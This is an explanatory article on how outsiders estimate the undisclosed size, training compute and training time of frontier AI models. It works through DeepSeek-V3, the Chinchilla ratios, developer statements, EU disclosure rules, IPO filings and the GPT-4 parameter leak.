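# How outsiders estimate the undisclosed size, compute and training time of frontier AI models

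## What is kept secret and the arithmetic that connects it

A large language model is a program that learns to predict text. People who follow the field usually describe one by its size, the computation used to train it and how long the training took. Leading developers once published these figures fairly freely, but most no longer do, so forecasters, journalists and rival engineers estimate them from evidence such as official remarks, leaks, chip counts, prices and the speed at which a model answers. The estimates vary a great deal in quality, but nearly all rely on the same few calculations.

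AI companies can differ widely in how much they disclose. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its model DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024, it published the model's size, the amount of training text, the number of chips and the hours they ran. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by the company's engineers, added daily throughput and efficiency measurements. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report*, published in March 2023, contains pages of exam scores and confirms that GPT-4 is a Transformer, the standard neural-network design for language, but it does not disclose the model's size, hardware, training compute, dataset construction or training method. Its chart of how well OpenAI predicted GPT-4's performance from smaller models shows compute only relative to GPT-4's, which is set to 1.

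OpenAI explained the omission by "the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of large models. A rival who knew the size of GPT-4 and the amount of text it was trained on would know the ratio of model size to training data, and could estimate what each answer costs to produce.

Outsiders want the figures because performance tracks them. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that a model's prediction error falls smoothly as parameters, data and compute grow, with some of the trends holding over more than seven orders of magnitude. OpenAI used the same regularity to forecast some of GPT-4's results from runs with no more than a thousandth of the compute. Anyone who projects AI progress by extending the compute trend needs to know its current level. Training compute also matters legally because EU law presumes that a model has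 "high-impact capabilities" once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10²⁵ operations, according to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025).

### Sizes, tokens and operations

A parameter is an adjustable number inside the model. Training sets it, and it stays fixed while the model answers questions. In a dense model, nearly every parameter helps process every token, the unit of text (often part of a word) that the model reads and writes. In a mixture-of-experts model, a router sends each token through only a few of many parallel blocks, called "experts". Such a model has two sizes, its total parameters (all those it stores) and its active parameters (those that process any one token). The French technology site Clubic reports that Mistral Large 4 has about 1,050 billion total parameters and 52 billion active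 ones, and that the inactive ones still take up memory.

DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for each token. Because DeepSeek published the model's dimensions, anyone can check these figures. *Memory Analysis on the Training Course of DeepSeek Models* (2025) does this layer by layer. A typical layer has about 11.5 billion parameters: 257 experts with about 44 million each, plus 187 million for attention, the mechanism that relates a token to those before it. The model uses only nine of the 257 experts for each token, so about 0.58 billion of the layer's parameters are active. Adding up all 61 layers (the first three have no experts) and the tables that convert tokens to numbers and back gives 671 billion total parameters and about 37 billion active ones.

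Training tokens measure how much text a model processes in training. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations in the run that produced the model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). FLOP per second, which is often confused with FLOP, measures speed. Training duration is how long the run takes, in days or months. Training on more tokens doesn't always take longer, because a larger cluster processes the same text faster. Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that the run achieves. Chips lose the rest waiting for memory, the network and other chips.

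### Two ways to count one run

An outsider can reach training compute from the model or from the machines. The operation count starts from the model:

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

The hardware count starts from the machines:

training compute = chips × peak speed per chip × utilisation × time

The factor of 6 comes from Kaplan and colleagues. To process a token, the model multiplies each active parameter by an incoming value and adds the product to a running sum, which takes two operations per parameter. Training then works backward through the network to calculate how each parameter should change, which takes about twice as many operations. *CWM* (2025), a paper on a model for writing code, explains that every layer needs one set of corrections for its parameters and another for its inputs, and each set takes a further multiplication and addition per parameter.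 The backward pass therefore adds four operations to the forward pass's two, for a total of six per parameter for each token.

This shortcut leaves out the part of attention that takes more computation as the text in view gets longer, which was small in the models Kaplan and colleagues studied. A comparison by Zhao and colleagues shows how much that part matters today. They counted the operations per token for four models at a sequence length of 4,096 tokens.

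| Model | Active parameters | Six times that | Count by Zhao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2 | 21 billion | 126 billion | 155 billion |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 37 billion | 222 billion | 250 billion |
| Qwen-72B (dense) | 72 billion | 432 billion | 394 billion |
| Llama 405B (dense) | 405 billion | 2,430 billion | 2,448 billion |

So the shortcut is accurate to within about 20% in either direction, though it undercounts by more when models train on very long texts. Researchers also disagree on whether to count the embedding parameters, the tables that turn tokens into numbers. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) found that the fitted exponent of a scaling law varies between 0.065 and 0.074 depending on conventions of this kind. This complicates fitting scaling laws but hardly affects estimates for frontier models, because embeddings account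 for a smaller share of the computation as models grow.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that keeps a public database of AI models, prefers the operation count where the inputs exist, according to its method page, *Estimation*. The hardware count usually needs a guess about utilisation, which Epoch AI puts at 30–50% for large runs. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines include an annex on estimating training compute with the same two approaches, which it calls hardware-based and architecture-based.

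PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* gives the permitted error as 30%. A developer with its own logs can stay within that limit, but outsiders rarely can.

### DeepSeek-V3, counted both ways

DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens. The operation count is therefore

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

For the hardware count, DeepSeek gave a rate of 180,000 chip-hours per trillion tokens, which comes to 2.664 million chip-hours for pretraining, the long first stage on large amounts of text. The chips were Nvidia H800s, a version of the H100 with slower links between chips to satisfy export rules. In BF16, a 16-bit number format common in training, an H800 peaks at about 989 trillion operations per second. At peak speed, 2.664 million chip-hours would produce 9.5 × 10²⁴ operations. The two counts match if utilisation was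 35%, well inside Epoch AI's usual range.

Any compute estimate can be reconciled with any number of chip-hours at some utilisation, so the check depends on whether that utilisation is believable. If DeepSeek had claimed a third of the hours, its chips would have had to run at 104% of their peak, which is impossible. Three times the hours would have meant 12%, which would be oddly wasteful. The check can therefore expose a gross misstatement but would miss an error of 30%. Published inputs also don't always agree closely. A personal page, *DeepSeek V3 & R1 Demystified*, calculates 42.9% utilisation for Meta's Llama 3 405B but lists the reported figure as 38%.

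Zhao and colleagues report figures that allow a tighter check without guessing utilisation. Their cluster of 2,048 chips processed 272.8 billion tokens a day. At that pace, 14.8 trillion tokens take 54 days, or 2.67 million chip-hours, almost exactly the published total. Both numbers come from the same company, so the match shows only that they are consistent with each other.

The engineers calculated a utilisation of 39%, rather than the 35% above, because they included attention in their count of operations. This gives 250 billion operations per token, while the shortcut gives 222 billion. They also list 44%, which follows a convention of counting all token-to-token comparisons, including the half that the model never needs.

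The number format moves the result much further. DeepSeek did part of the arithmetic in FP8, an 8-bit format in which the same chip has roughly twice the peak speed. Dividing the same 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations by different peaks gives this:

| Assumed peak per chip (operations per second) | Utilisation |
|---|---|
| 989 trillion (BF16) | 35% |
| 1,500 trillion (FP8, PCIe card) | 23% |
| 1,700 trillion (FP8, minus the part of the chip reserved for communication) | 20% |
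| 2,000 trillion (FP8, whole chip) | 17% |

The 23% comes from Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1*, which assumed the PCIe version of the H800. Zhao and colleagues later said that DeepSeek uses the SXM version, so the assumption was wrong. The error was harmless here because Epoch AI already had the operation count. The 20% comes from *DeepSeek V3 & R1 Demystified*.

Working in the other direction, from an assumed utilisation to compute, is risky. An estimate for DeepSeek V3 in *artemium's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, took an FP8 peak of 1,400 trillion operations per second, 2.8 million chip-hours and 40% utilisation. The result was 5.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, 1.7 times the operation count. Utilisation of 40% is ordinary when measured against a 16-bit peak, but DeepSeek's was far lower against the 8-bit peak, partly because only some of the work runs in eight bits. For that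 reason, Interconnects' *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models* puts the speed gain from 8-bit arithmetic below the nominal doubling. Outsiders would not have noticed the discrepancy for a model with no published token count.

### The final run and everything else

These calculations cover a single training run. R&D compute is all the computation a developer uses to develop models, including experiments and abandoned runs. Zhao and colleagues describe some of the preparation for V3. The team first tested each new technique on small models and tried FP8 training on versions of DeepSeek-V2 with 16 billion and 230 billion parameters, then combined everything in one full-scale run. The 2.664 million hours include none of that preparation.

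Confusing the chips a company has access to with the chips it used in a training run can produce very large errors. In *DeepSeek Debates*, the chip-industry analysts at SemiAnalysis believe that DeepSeek has access to around 50,000 chips of the H100's generation, shared with the investment firm High-Flyer and used for trading, research and serving users as well as training. Counting the whole fleet as hardware for the 54-day run would overstate the number of chips in it by a factor of about 24.

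Even the definition of the final run is a matter of convention. DeepSeek's total of 2.788 million chip-hours includes later stages that add about 5% to the pretraining figure. Epoch AI records fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model, in a separate column. The EU's broader count includes fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data, according to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*. Two people can therefore publish different training compute figures for the same model without either making a mistake.

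### Why one known number does not give the rest

Suppose an outsider has a good estimate of compute and nothing else. The operation count then fixes the *product* of active parameters and tokens, and a small model with a lot of text fits as well as a large model with little. To split the product, estimators usually assume a ratio. Write C for compute, N for parameters, D for tokens and r for tokens per parameter, so that D = rN. Then C = 6rN², and

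N = √(C / 6r),  D = √(rC / 6).

The customary value of r is 20 tokens per parameter. It comes from research on compute-optimal training, which looks for the split between parameters and tokens that gives the best model for a fixed amount of training compute. Kaplan and colleagues had concluded that most of any extra compute should go into a larger model. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), the DeepMind paper that introduced the Chinchilla model, found instead that parameters and tokens should grow in about equal proportion.

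A short derivation shows where the constant comes from. The Chinchilla work describes a model's prediction error as

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β,

where E is the error that no amount of scale removes, and the other terms shrink as the model and its data grow. Holding C fixed and choosing N to make L as small as possible leads to the condition αA/N^α = βB/D^β. If the exponents α and β are equal, this reduces to D/N = (B/A)^(1/α), a ratio that stays the same at every budget. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) notes that with α at about 0.35, B must be about 2.85 times A to recover the familiar figure, and 2.85^(1/0.35) is indeed 20. Chinchilla itself had 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens. Older models such as GPT-3 and Gopher had only one or two tokens per parameter, according to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026).

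The trouble is that "optimal" here refers to training alone. A developer that expects to serve millions of users has good reason to train a smaller model on far more text, since every later answer then costs less. The ratios in use today show it. DatologyAI's *Insights from Multilingual Curation for a 20-Trillion-Token Dataset* (2026) mentions Trinity Large, with 13 billion active parameters and 17 trillion tokens (about 1,300 per active parameter), and a small model, LFM-2.5-1.2B, with 28 trillion tokens for 1.2 billion parameters, which is over 23,000. Applied to a hypothetical run of 10²⁵ FLOP, a few of these precedents give very different models:

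| Tokens per parameter | Precedent | Parameters | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | GPT-3, Gopher | 910 billion | 1.8 trillion |
| 20 | Chinchilla | 290 billion | 5.8 trillion |
| 400 | DeepSeek-V3 (active) | 65 billion | 26 trillion |
| 1,300 | Trinity Large (active) | 36 billion | 47 trillion |

The square root reduces a tenfold error in r to a threefold error in N, but the rule can still be far off. Given DeepSeek-V3's true compute and the customary r of 20, an outsider would infer 165 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion tokens. That parameter estimate is more than four times the real active count and a quarter of the real total. Neither formula includes total parameters. Two mixture-of-experts models can have the same number of active parameters, tokens, chips and training days while one has several times as many total parameters, so estimating total size requires other evidence.

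In the first weeks after GPT-4 appeared, *Fundamentals of Generative Large Language Models and Perspectives in Cyber-Defense* (2023) made two estimates of its size from the performance curve in OpenAI's report. The scaling law of Kaplan and colleagues gave about 17 trillion parameters and 28 trillion training tokens, though the paper doubted that so much text could have been found. Proportions from Google's Switch Transformer, a mixture-of-experts model, gave about 1.1 trillion parameters and 2 trillion tokens. Because both estimates used the same curve, the fifteenfold difference in size came entirely from the assumed design.

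### Stated, reported, inferred

Because these estimates depend heavily on assumptions, the source of each number matters. A *stated* figure is one a developer gave about its own model in a traceable source. A *reported* figure reaches the public through someone else, in a leak, a press story, a rival's remark or a recollection of what somebody said. An *inferred* figure is an outsider's calculation from indirect evidence and assumptions.

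DeepSeek states that V3 has 37 billion active parameters. The model's training compute, 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, is inferred from stated inputs, with little room for error. Epoch AI also inferred its compute figure for GPT-4, but from secondhand reports about the hardware and training time, and it gives the figure its lowest confidence grade. The labels "stated" and "inferred" describe only where a figure came from, so a stated figure can still be wrong or misleading.

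A developer's published figure can also easily be mislabelled as an outside estimate, even for a model as well documented as DeepSeek-V3. *DeepResearchEval* (2026), a paper on automatic fact-checking, includes a test claim that DeepSeek-V3 cost about $5.6 million and took "2,788M" chip-hours. The checking model correctly caught the unit error, which made the true figure of 2.788 million a thousand times too high. But it also dismissed the $5.6 million as a "community-derived estimate", when DeepSeek had published that sum itself by pricing its chip-hours at an assumed two dollars each. A human annotator had accepted the whole claim, and the final review agreed with the model that it was wrong, citing only the unit error.

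## What developers have said about their own models

DeepSeek published enough about V3 for anyone to recalculate the figures for its training run. Developers of closed models rarely disclose that much, but some of their remarks give an exact number, and others give a rough range or only a comparison with an earlier model. Regulators and stock exchanges also require some disclosures, though most of what becomes public this way is financial.

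### Exact sizes from Elon Musk

The most precise figures come from Elon Musk, whose company xAI makes the Grok models. SpaceX, which he also runs, acquired xAI on 2 February 2026, according to SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Musk has given these sizes:

| Date | Model | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Grok 5, then planned | 6 trillion |
| February 2026 | Grok 4.20 | about 0.5 trillion |
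| April 2026 | Six unnamed models in training | 1 trillion (two), 1.5 trillion (two), 6 trillion, 10 trillion |
| June 2026 | V9, the base of Grok 4.5 | 1.5 trillion |
| September 2026 | Grok 4.8 | 2.5 trillion |

Some of these reached the public indirectly. *Grok 4.20 Emerges as Practical AI Contender, Challenging Frontier Models* (gentic.news, 2026) reported that Musk had confirmed the February figure to Brian Wang of the site NextBigFuture. In June Musk himself posted that Grok 4.5 was "based on our 1.5T V9 foundation model". NDTV Profit (2026) described that model as about three times the size of "v8-small", the 0.5-trillion-parameter model then used by Grok users on X. The Chinese site IT之家 reported the September post in *马斯克：Grok 4.8模型本周完成训练，参数量2.5万亿* (2026).

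The April figures come from Musk's list of models training at Colossus 2, xAI's newer data centre. The Russian vc.ru article *Илон Маск заявил, что xAI обучает модель на 10 трлн параметров* gives 4.6 trillion parameters where Musk wrote 6 trillion.

None of these statements includes active parameters or training tokens, and the operation count needs both. For V9, plausible values of each give very different amounts of training compute:

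| Share of parameters active | Active parameters | FLOP with 15 trillion tokens | FLOP with 50 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5%, roughly as in DeepSeek-V3 and Mistral Large 4 | 75 billion | 6.8 × 10²⁴ | 2.3 × 10²⁵ |
| 25%, as in xAI's Grok-1 | 375 billion | 3.4 × 10²⁵ | 1.1 × 10²⁶ |
| 100%, a dense model | 1,500 billion | 1.4 × 10²⁶ | 4.5 × 10²⁶ |

The largest result is 67 times the smallest. The bottom row is unlikely because a dense model of this size would be very expensive to run, but the other two rows still differ by a factor of up to 17. Even the comparison with v8-small is hard to convert into a compute ratio. V9 took three times as much compute as v8-small if xAI kept the same active share and number of tokens, but nine times as much if it kept the active share and tripled the tokens.

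Sizes also don't always rise with version numbers. Musk told the investor Ron Baron in November 2025 that Grok 3 and Grok 4 were based on a 3-trillion-parameter model, six times the size he later gave for Grok 4.20.

Musk's figures for unfinished models are less reliable, because plans change. The April list has no model with 2.5 trillion parameters, but five months later he gave that size for Grok 4.8. Grok 5 was still unreleased a year after he gave its size. In November 2026 he predicted that it would surpass Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 within "2 or 3 months", according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Admits Grok 4.8 Is 'Not as Good' as Anthropic Rival* (2026). He has also given sizes for Claude models, but as a rival he has no access to their weights.

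### A cost range and a ceiling from Anthropic

Anthropic has not published parameter counts for Claude, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has given a rough training cost for one model. In his essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, published in January 2025 when DeepSeek's low training bill was causing alarm in the United States, he described Claude 3.5 Sonnet as a mid-sized model that had cost "a few $10M's" to train, and declined to be more exact.

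Dividing the cost by a price per chip-hour gives chip-hours, which the hardware count converts into training compute. This calculation assumes that Anthropic used H100s, which have the same 16-bit peak speed as DeepSeek's H800s, or equally cost-effective hardware. "A few" tens of millions could mean anything from $20 million to, at a stretch, $90 million.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
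| Training cost | $20 million | $40 million | $90 million |
| Price per chip-hour | $3.00 | $2.50 | $2.00 |
| Utilisation | 30% | 40% | 50% |
| Training compute (FLOP) | 7 × 10²⁴ | 2.3 × 10²⁵ | 8 × 10²⁵ |

Amodei's remark therefore puts Claude 3.5 Sonnet's training compute in a range whose top is roughly eleven times its bottom, and probably below 10²⁶ FLOP. The high estimate would reach 10²⁶ only if chips cost less than about $1.60 an hour or much of the training used 8-bit arithmetic. These bounds apply to a single training run only if Amodei's figure covered a single run. It probably did, since he was comparing Sonnet with DeepSeek's published cost, which covered only the final run, but he did not say what his figure included.

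In the same passage Amodei denied that a larger or more expensive model had played any part in training Claude 3.5 Sonnet. According to a rumour at the time, Anthropic had trained a bigger model, kept it private and used its output to train Sonnet. If that had been true, the cost of Sonnet's own training run would have left out much of the computation behind it. The denial covers only Sonnet's training, so Anthropic may still have had a larger model at the time.

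Anthropic gave its next figure while correcting a blog post. In February 2025, Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton School, published a post on his blog *One Useful Thing* that treated Claude 3.7 Sonnet as one of a new generation of models trained with over 10²⁶ FLOP. After Anthropic contacted him, Mollick added a note that, according to the company, the model "would not be considered a 10^26 FLOP model" and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars.

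The figure evidently came from the developer, but the public has only Mollick's account, so it is a reported figure rather than a stated one. It is still good evidence, since Anthropic approached him to fix an error and he had no obvious reason to misrepresent the answer. The upper limit is slightly uncertain, because someone who says that a model would not be "considered" a 10²⁶ model may be thinking in orders of magnitude.

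The cost is the same as for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the same assumptions give the same range of 7 × 10²⁴ to 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That range includes the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, so neither remark is enough to tell whether these models crossed it.

### Ten times the compute of what?

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and described it as its largest model, but gave no parameter count or compute figure. Two months later it published a video, *Pre-Training GPT-4.5*, in which members of the team discussed the training run. The supercomputing specialist Glenn Lockwood has transcribed and annotated parts of it.

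Amin Tootoonchian, OpenAI's chief system architect, said there that the team was "aiming for another 10x jump". He did not name the baseline, but it was probably GPT-4, because he had just been comparing the two models' software and a speaker in the same video described OpenAI's "convention of each major number of GPT as a 100x increment". Two tenfold increases make a hundredfold one, so half a step, from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, should mean about ten times the compute. These figures are easy to mix up. In his note on the 100x remark, Lockwood wrote that GPT-4.5 was not GPT-5 because it missed the "10x criteria", although the convention he had just quoted was 100x.

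Even with the baseline settled, OpenAI's tenfold increase could mean ten times the operations or ten times the "effective compute", a measure developers also use that counts better algorithms as though they were extra hardware. Ten times the operations would be about 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, if Epoch AI's low-confidence figure of 2 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4 is right. If OpenAI's algorithms had become three times as efficient since GPT-4, a tenfold gain in effective compute would have needed only 3.3 times the operations, or about 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Tootoonchian was discussing how to find enough machines, which favours the reading of ten times the operations, though not decisively.

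The GPT-4.5 system card, OpenAI's safety document for the model, as first released, called GPT-4.5 OpenAI's largest model and credited it with "improving on GPT-4's computational efficiency by more than 10x". Taken literally, that means GPT-4.5 needed less than a tenth of the computation for a comparable result. This is a claim about efficiency, so it isn't evidence that training GPT-4.5 used ten times GPT-4's compute. If GPT-4.5 did use ten times the operations at ten times the efficiency, its effective compute would be a hundred times GPT-4's, enough for a full step in GPT version number.

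TechCrunch reported that OpenAI revised the GPT-4.5 system card shortly after release, removing a statement that the model "is not a frontier model". The statement contained no number, but it affected how people read the numbers around it, because it could lead them to conclude that OpenAI did not consider its largest model its best. Anyone who cites the card therefore has to say which version they mean.

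Tootoonchian was more concrete when he said, in roughly these words, that GPT-4.5 needed more compute than was available as part of one cluster, so OpenAI trained it across several. This gives a rough lower bound, since the run needed more chips than OpenAI could get in any one place. But he did not give the number of clusters, their size or the type of chip, and a single cluster may have been large enough but busy with other work.

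The remark also affects estimates based on hardware. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes training across data centres as less efficient than training in one place, so an outsider who counts the chips and assumes ordinary utilisation may overestimate the compute. The team also mentioned "a number of very large de-risking runs", which are trials meant to catch problems before the main run. These runs count as R&D compute, and OpenAI has not said how much they used.

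The naming convention stopped working soon afterwards. Transformer notes that GPT-5 would have needed about 10²⁷ FLOP of pretraining to fit the convention. Epoch AI concluded that it used less pretraining compute than GPT-4.5.

### What the EU collects and what it publishes

Annex XI of the EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to document much of what these remarks leave out, including the number of parameters, the computation used in training, the training time and the model's known or estimated energy consumption. Providers must give this information on request to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises such models. The requirement has applied to new models since August 2025, and providers of models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply.

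Little of this reaches the public. Companies that build products on a model are entitled to a shorter set of documents, listed in Annex XII, which includes the architecture and the number of parameters but not compute or training time. Trade-secret rules protect both sets.

Providers must publish a summary of their training data. In the Commission's template, they report the amount of text in broad bands, the highest of which is anything over 10 trillion tokens. DeepSeek-V3, trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, would fall in the same band as a model trained on 100 trillion. The band gives an estimator a lower bound on tokens and, if the number of active parameters is known, a lower bound on compute.

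The Act also provides for a public list of models with "systemic risk". A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has passed, or will pass, 10²⁵ FLOP, so the Commission may hold exact figures for models whose compute outsiders can estimate only to within a factor of ten. Listing suggests that a model is above the threshold but does not prove it, because the Commission can designate models on other grounds. Absence from the list is even weaker evidence that a model is below the threshold, since a provider can argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite its compute.

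### What the prospectuses contain

Before a company sells shares to the public in the United States, it must file a prospectus on a form called an S-1, and investors can sue over false statements in it. SpaceX filed publicly in May 2026. Anthropic submitted a draft confidentially in June (Anthropic, 2026) and made its prospectus public on 26 October. Its shares began trading on 19 November, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). OpenAI has also filed a draft confidentially, so outsiders cannot read it, and has put off its listing until 2027, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* (2026).

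SpaceX's prospectus was much vaguer about model size than Musk had been on X. It described the next generation of Grok only as reaching "multiple trillions of parameters", according to *xAI burned $6.4B last year* (2026). That would fit the 2.5-trillion-parameter model as well as the 6- and 10-trillion ones. The company was more specific about hardware, saying that its two Colossus sites total about 1 gigawatt and that it used them to train Grok and to answer users. Futurum Group's *SpaceX S-1* adds that $7.72 billion of the company's $10.1 billion in capital spending in the first quarter of 2026 went into AI infrastructure.

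In the same prospectus, SpaceX disclosed that Anthropic, a competitor, had agreed to pay it $1.25 billion a month for computing capacity through May 2029 (quoted in Manuel, *SpaceX Files Its S-1*, 2026). When Anthropic published its own prospectus five months later, the commitment had grown to as much as $120.5 billion, or about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026).

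Prospectuses also change between versions, as the GPT-4.5 system card did. Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX's IPO filing* analyses a passage SpaceX removed about the economics of its AI infrastructure.

Anthropic's filing is the best public record of what a frontier developer spends on compute. In the first half of 2026, the company spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure, including $2.38 billion to serve paying customers. Tom's Hardware estimates that free access to Claude took at most another $0.64 billion. That leaves at least $5.93 billion, or 66%, for training, research and Anthropic's own use of Claude. This is close to what Anthropic spent on R&D compute, but it is too high by the unknown amount spent on internal use.

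The filing also gives context for Anthropic's earlier remarks. By the same method, Tom's Hardware estimates that training, research and internal use cost at least $1.2 billion in the first half of 2025, when Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out. A run costing between $20 million and $90 million would be about 1.7% to 7.5% of that. A final run can be cheap even when the research programme is very expensive, so an outsider who divided the half-year's budget by the number of new models would have overestimated Sonnet's training compute many times over.

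Anthropic withheld the figures that would connect its spending to a particular model. It did not say how it divides compute between training, research and serving. It listed the chips it uses (Amazon's Trainium, Google's TPUs, and Nvidia and AMD GPUs) without giving the share of each or the power they draw. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026) reports that the company did disclose that it had delayed training a powerful new model over security concerns. Estimates of training time based on the gap between two releases have to allow for such delays, which most developers never announce.

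The filing also allowed a test of outside calculations. Anthropic left its total commitments blank in the October version. Tom's Hardware added up the deals it named and got between $782 billion and $807 billion, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, arrived at roughly $800 billion. In the amended version of 2 November, Anthropic put its purchases and leases at about $895.4 billion, nearly all of it for compute and infrastructure, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). The outside sums were 10–13% too low, perhaps because Anthropic had mentioned other deals without describing them. That is very close by the standards of this field, but the outsiders were adding up stated amounts and had to assume almost nothing. The money also pays for capacity that will arrive over the next decade, so it cannot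 be converted into the training compute of any current Claude.

### The words, the date and the model meant

A developer's statement describes one model on one date, in the developer's own terms. Musk's June post said that V9, the base model, has 1.5 trillion parameters. He added that Grok 4.5 had received data from the coding company Cursor in "supplemental training", and that reinforcement learning was still improving it. Those later stages would not normally change the parameter count, so it is reasonable to assume Grok 4.5 is the same size, but they do add compute and training time. Axios' *Musk's SpaceXAI releases new model, Grok 4.5* (2026) dates the release to 8 July. By then the model had used more training compute than V9, though Musk did not say how much more.

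Elon Musk's posts on Grok 4.8 show how much an estimate of training time can depend on what "training" means. On 14 September he wrote that the model would finish training that week and start reinforcement learning. On 10 November he wrote "Training (aka pre-training) is done", and that the model was now in reinforcement learning, as quoted in The News International's *Elon Musk announces Grok 4.8 featuring a full C++ stack rewrite*. In between, the team had cleaned up the fine-tuning data and rewritten the reinforcement learning software. Pretraining may have ended on schedule in September or weeks later, since the first post was a forecast and the second gave no end date. Estimates of training time would differ by about eight weeks depending on which post's date was used as the end of training.

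A model's name can also be ambiguous. Anthropic released two models called Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one in June 2024 and an upgraded one in October. Amodei wrote in January 2025 that Sonnet had been trained nine to twelve months earlier, between January and April 2024, which suggests he meant the June model. His cost range and his denial about a larger model may not apply to the October model, whose additional training he did not mention.

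## Leaks, suppliers and rivals

When a developer won't say how large a model is, an employee may give a reporter a figure, a chip supplier may put the model on a slide, or a competitor may compare it with his own. How far to trust such a claim depends first on how the speaker could have learned the number and whether he gains if people believe it. Precise figures are easier to check than vague ones, though the precision sometimes comes only from multiplying two rough numbers. A second source adds little if it got the number from the first. A claim is also easier to trust if later evidence, such as a legal filing or the release of the model itself, could prove it wrong.

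### How GPT-4 came to have 1.8 trillion parameters

OpenAI did not disclose GPT-4's size in its technical report. The commonly cited figure of about 1.8 trillion parameters emerged in less than four months in 2023.

The first number, which was lower, appeared in March 2023, when Semafor's *The secret history of Elon Musk, Sam Altman, and OpenAI* mentioned that GPT-4 "has 1 trillion parameters". The claim comes at the end of a paragraph about a supercomputer, and Semafor gave no source for it. Its reporter had spoken to eight people for the article, which is mostly about Musk's break with OpenAI in 2018. The technology site The Decoder then credited the parameter count to those eight people, although Semafor had not said that any of them supplied it.

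George Hotz, a programmer famous for hacking the iPhone, gave different numbers in June on the podcast Latent Space. He had founded the driver-assistance company Comma.ai and was starting another company to sell AI computers. When a host suggested that GPT-4 had a trillion parameters, Hotz replied that it was an eight-way mixture with "220 billion in each head", evidently meaning each expert. He also said that the model does 16 "inferences", without explaining what that meant, and that he knew only "some rough numbers".

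Hotz described eight experts of 220 billion parameters each but did not give a total. The Decoder published the product, 1.76 trillion, about a week later. The blogger Matt Rickard gave it as 1.2 trillion, apparently by mistake. Multiplying by eight assumes that the 220 billion includes only parameters the experts don't share. Experts in a mixture usually share the attention layers, so if the 220 billion included those layers, the total would count them eight times.

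Hotz didn't work at OpenAI and didn't say in the interview who had told him. He was also arguing that companies keep secrets to hide something unimpressive and that developers turn to mixtures when they run out of ideas. Soumith Chintala, a co-founder of PyTorch, software that many AI developers use, wrote on Twitter that he "might have heard the same", and guessed that people were sharing such information privately. This made Hotz's claim more credible, because Chintala was well placed to hear what engineers were saying. But it confirmed only that the rumour was going around, and both men may have heard it from the same person.

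On 10 July SemiAnalysis published a much more detailed account. Patel and Wong (2023), in *GPT-4 Architecture, Infrastructure, Training Dataset, Costs, Vision, MoE*, said that they had gathered information from "many sources". The free part of their article says only that GPT-4 has more than 1 trillion parameters and uses just some of them at a time. The detailed figures were for paying subscribers, but they soon leaked onto Twitter and the text-sharing site Pastebin, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4 architecture, datasets, costs and more leaked* (2023). Anyone without a subscription therefore knows them through summaries of an analyst's report on what unnamed people said. Other copies of the leak appear in Metaverse Imagen's *GPT-4 Tokens* and on a page by the AI commentator Alan Thompson, Thompson (2023), in *GPT 4*. Together they give these figures:

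| Quantity | Leaked figure | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | about 1.8 trillion, in 120 layers | The Decoder |
| Experts | 16 of about 111 billion parameters each, two used per token | The Decoder |
| Active parameters | about 280 billion | Thompson |
| Training tokens | about 13 trillion | The Decoder |
| Chips | about 25,000 Nvidia A100s | Metaverse Imagen |
| Training duration | 90 to 100 days | Metaverse Imagen |
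| Utilisation | 32% to 36% | Metaverse Imagen |
| Training compute | 2.15 × 10²⁵ FLOP | Metaverse Imagen |
| Training cost | about $63 million | The Decoder |

### Putting the leak into both formulas

In the operation count, any repeated passes over the same text count as extra tokens, since each pass takes the same computation as the first:

6 × 280 billion × 13 trillion ≈ 2.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

Thompson lists a larger dataset, an estimated 16 trillion tokens that may include repeats, which would raise the result to 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

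For the hardware count, an A100 has a 16-bit peak of 312 trillion operations per second, so 25,000 of them could perform 6.1 × 10²⁵ operations in 90 days or 6.7 × 10²⁵ in 100. Applying the leaked utilisation gives:

| Duration | At 32% utilisation | At 36% utilisation |
|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 1.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 2.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
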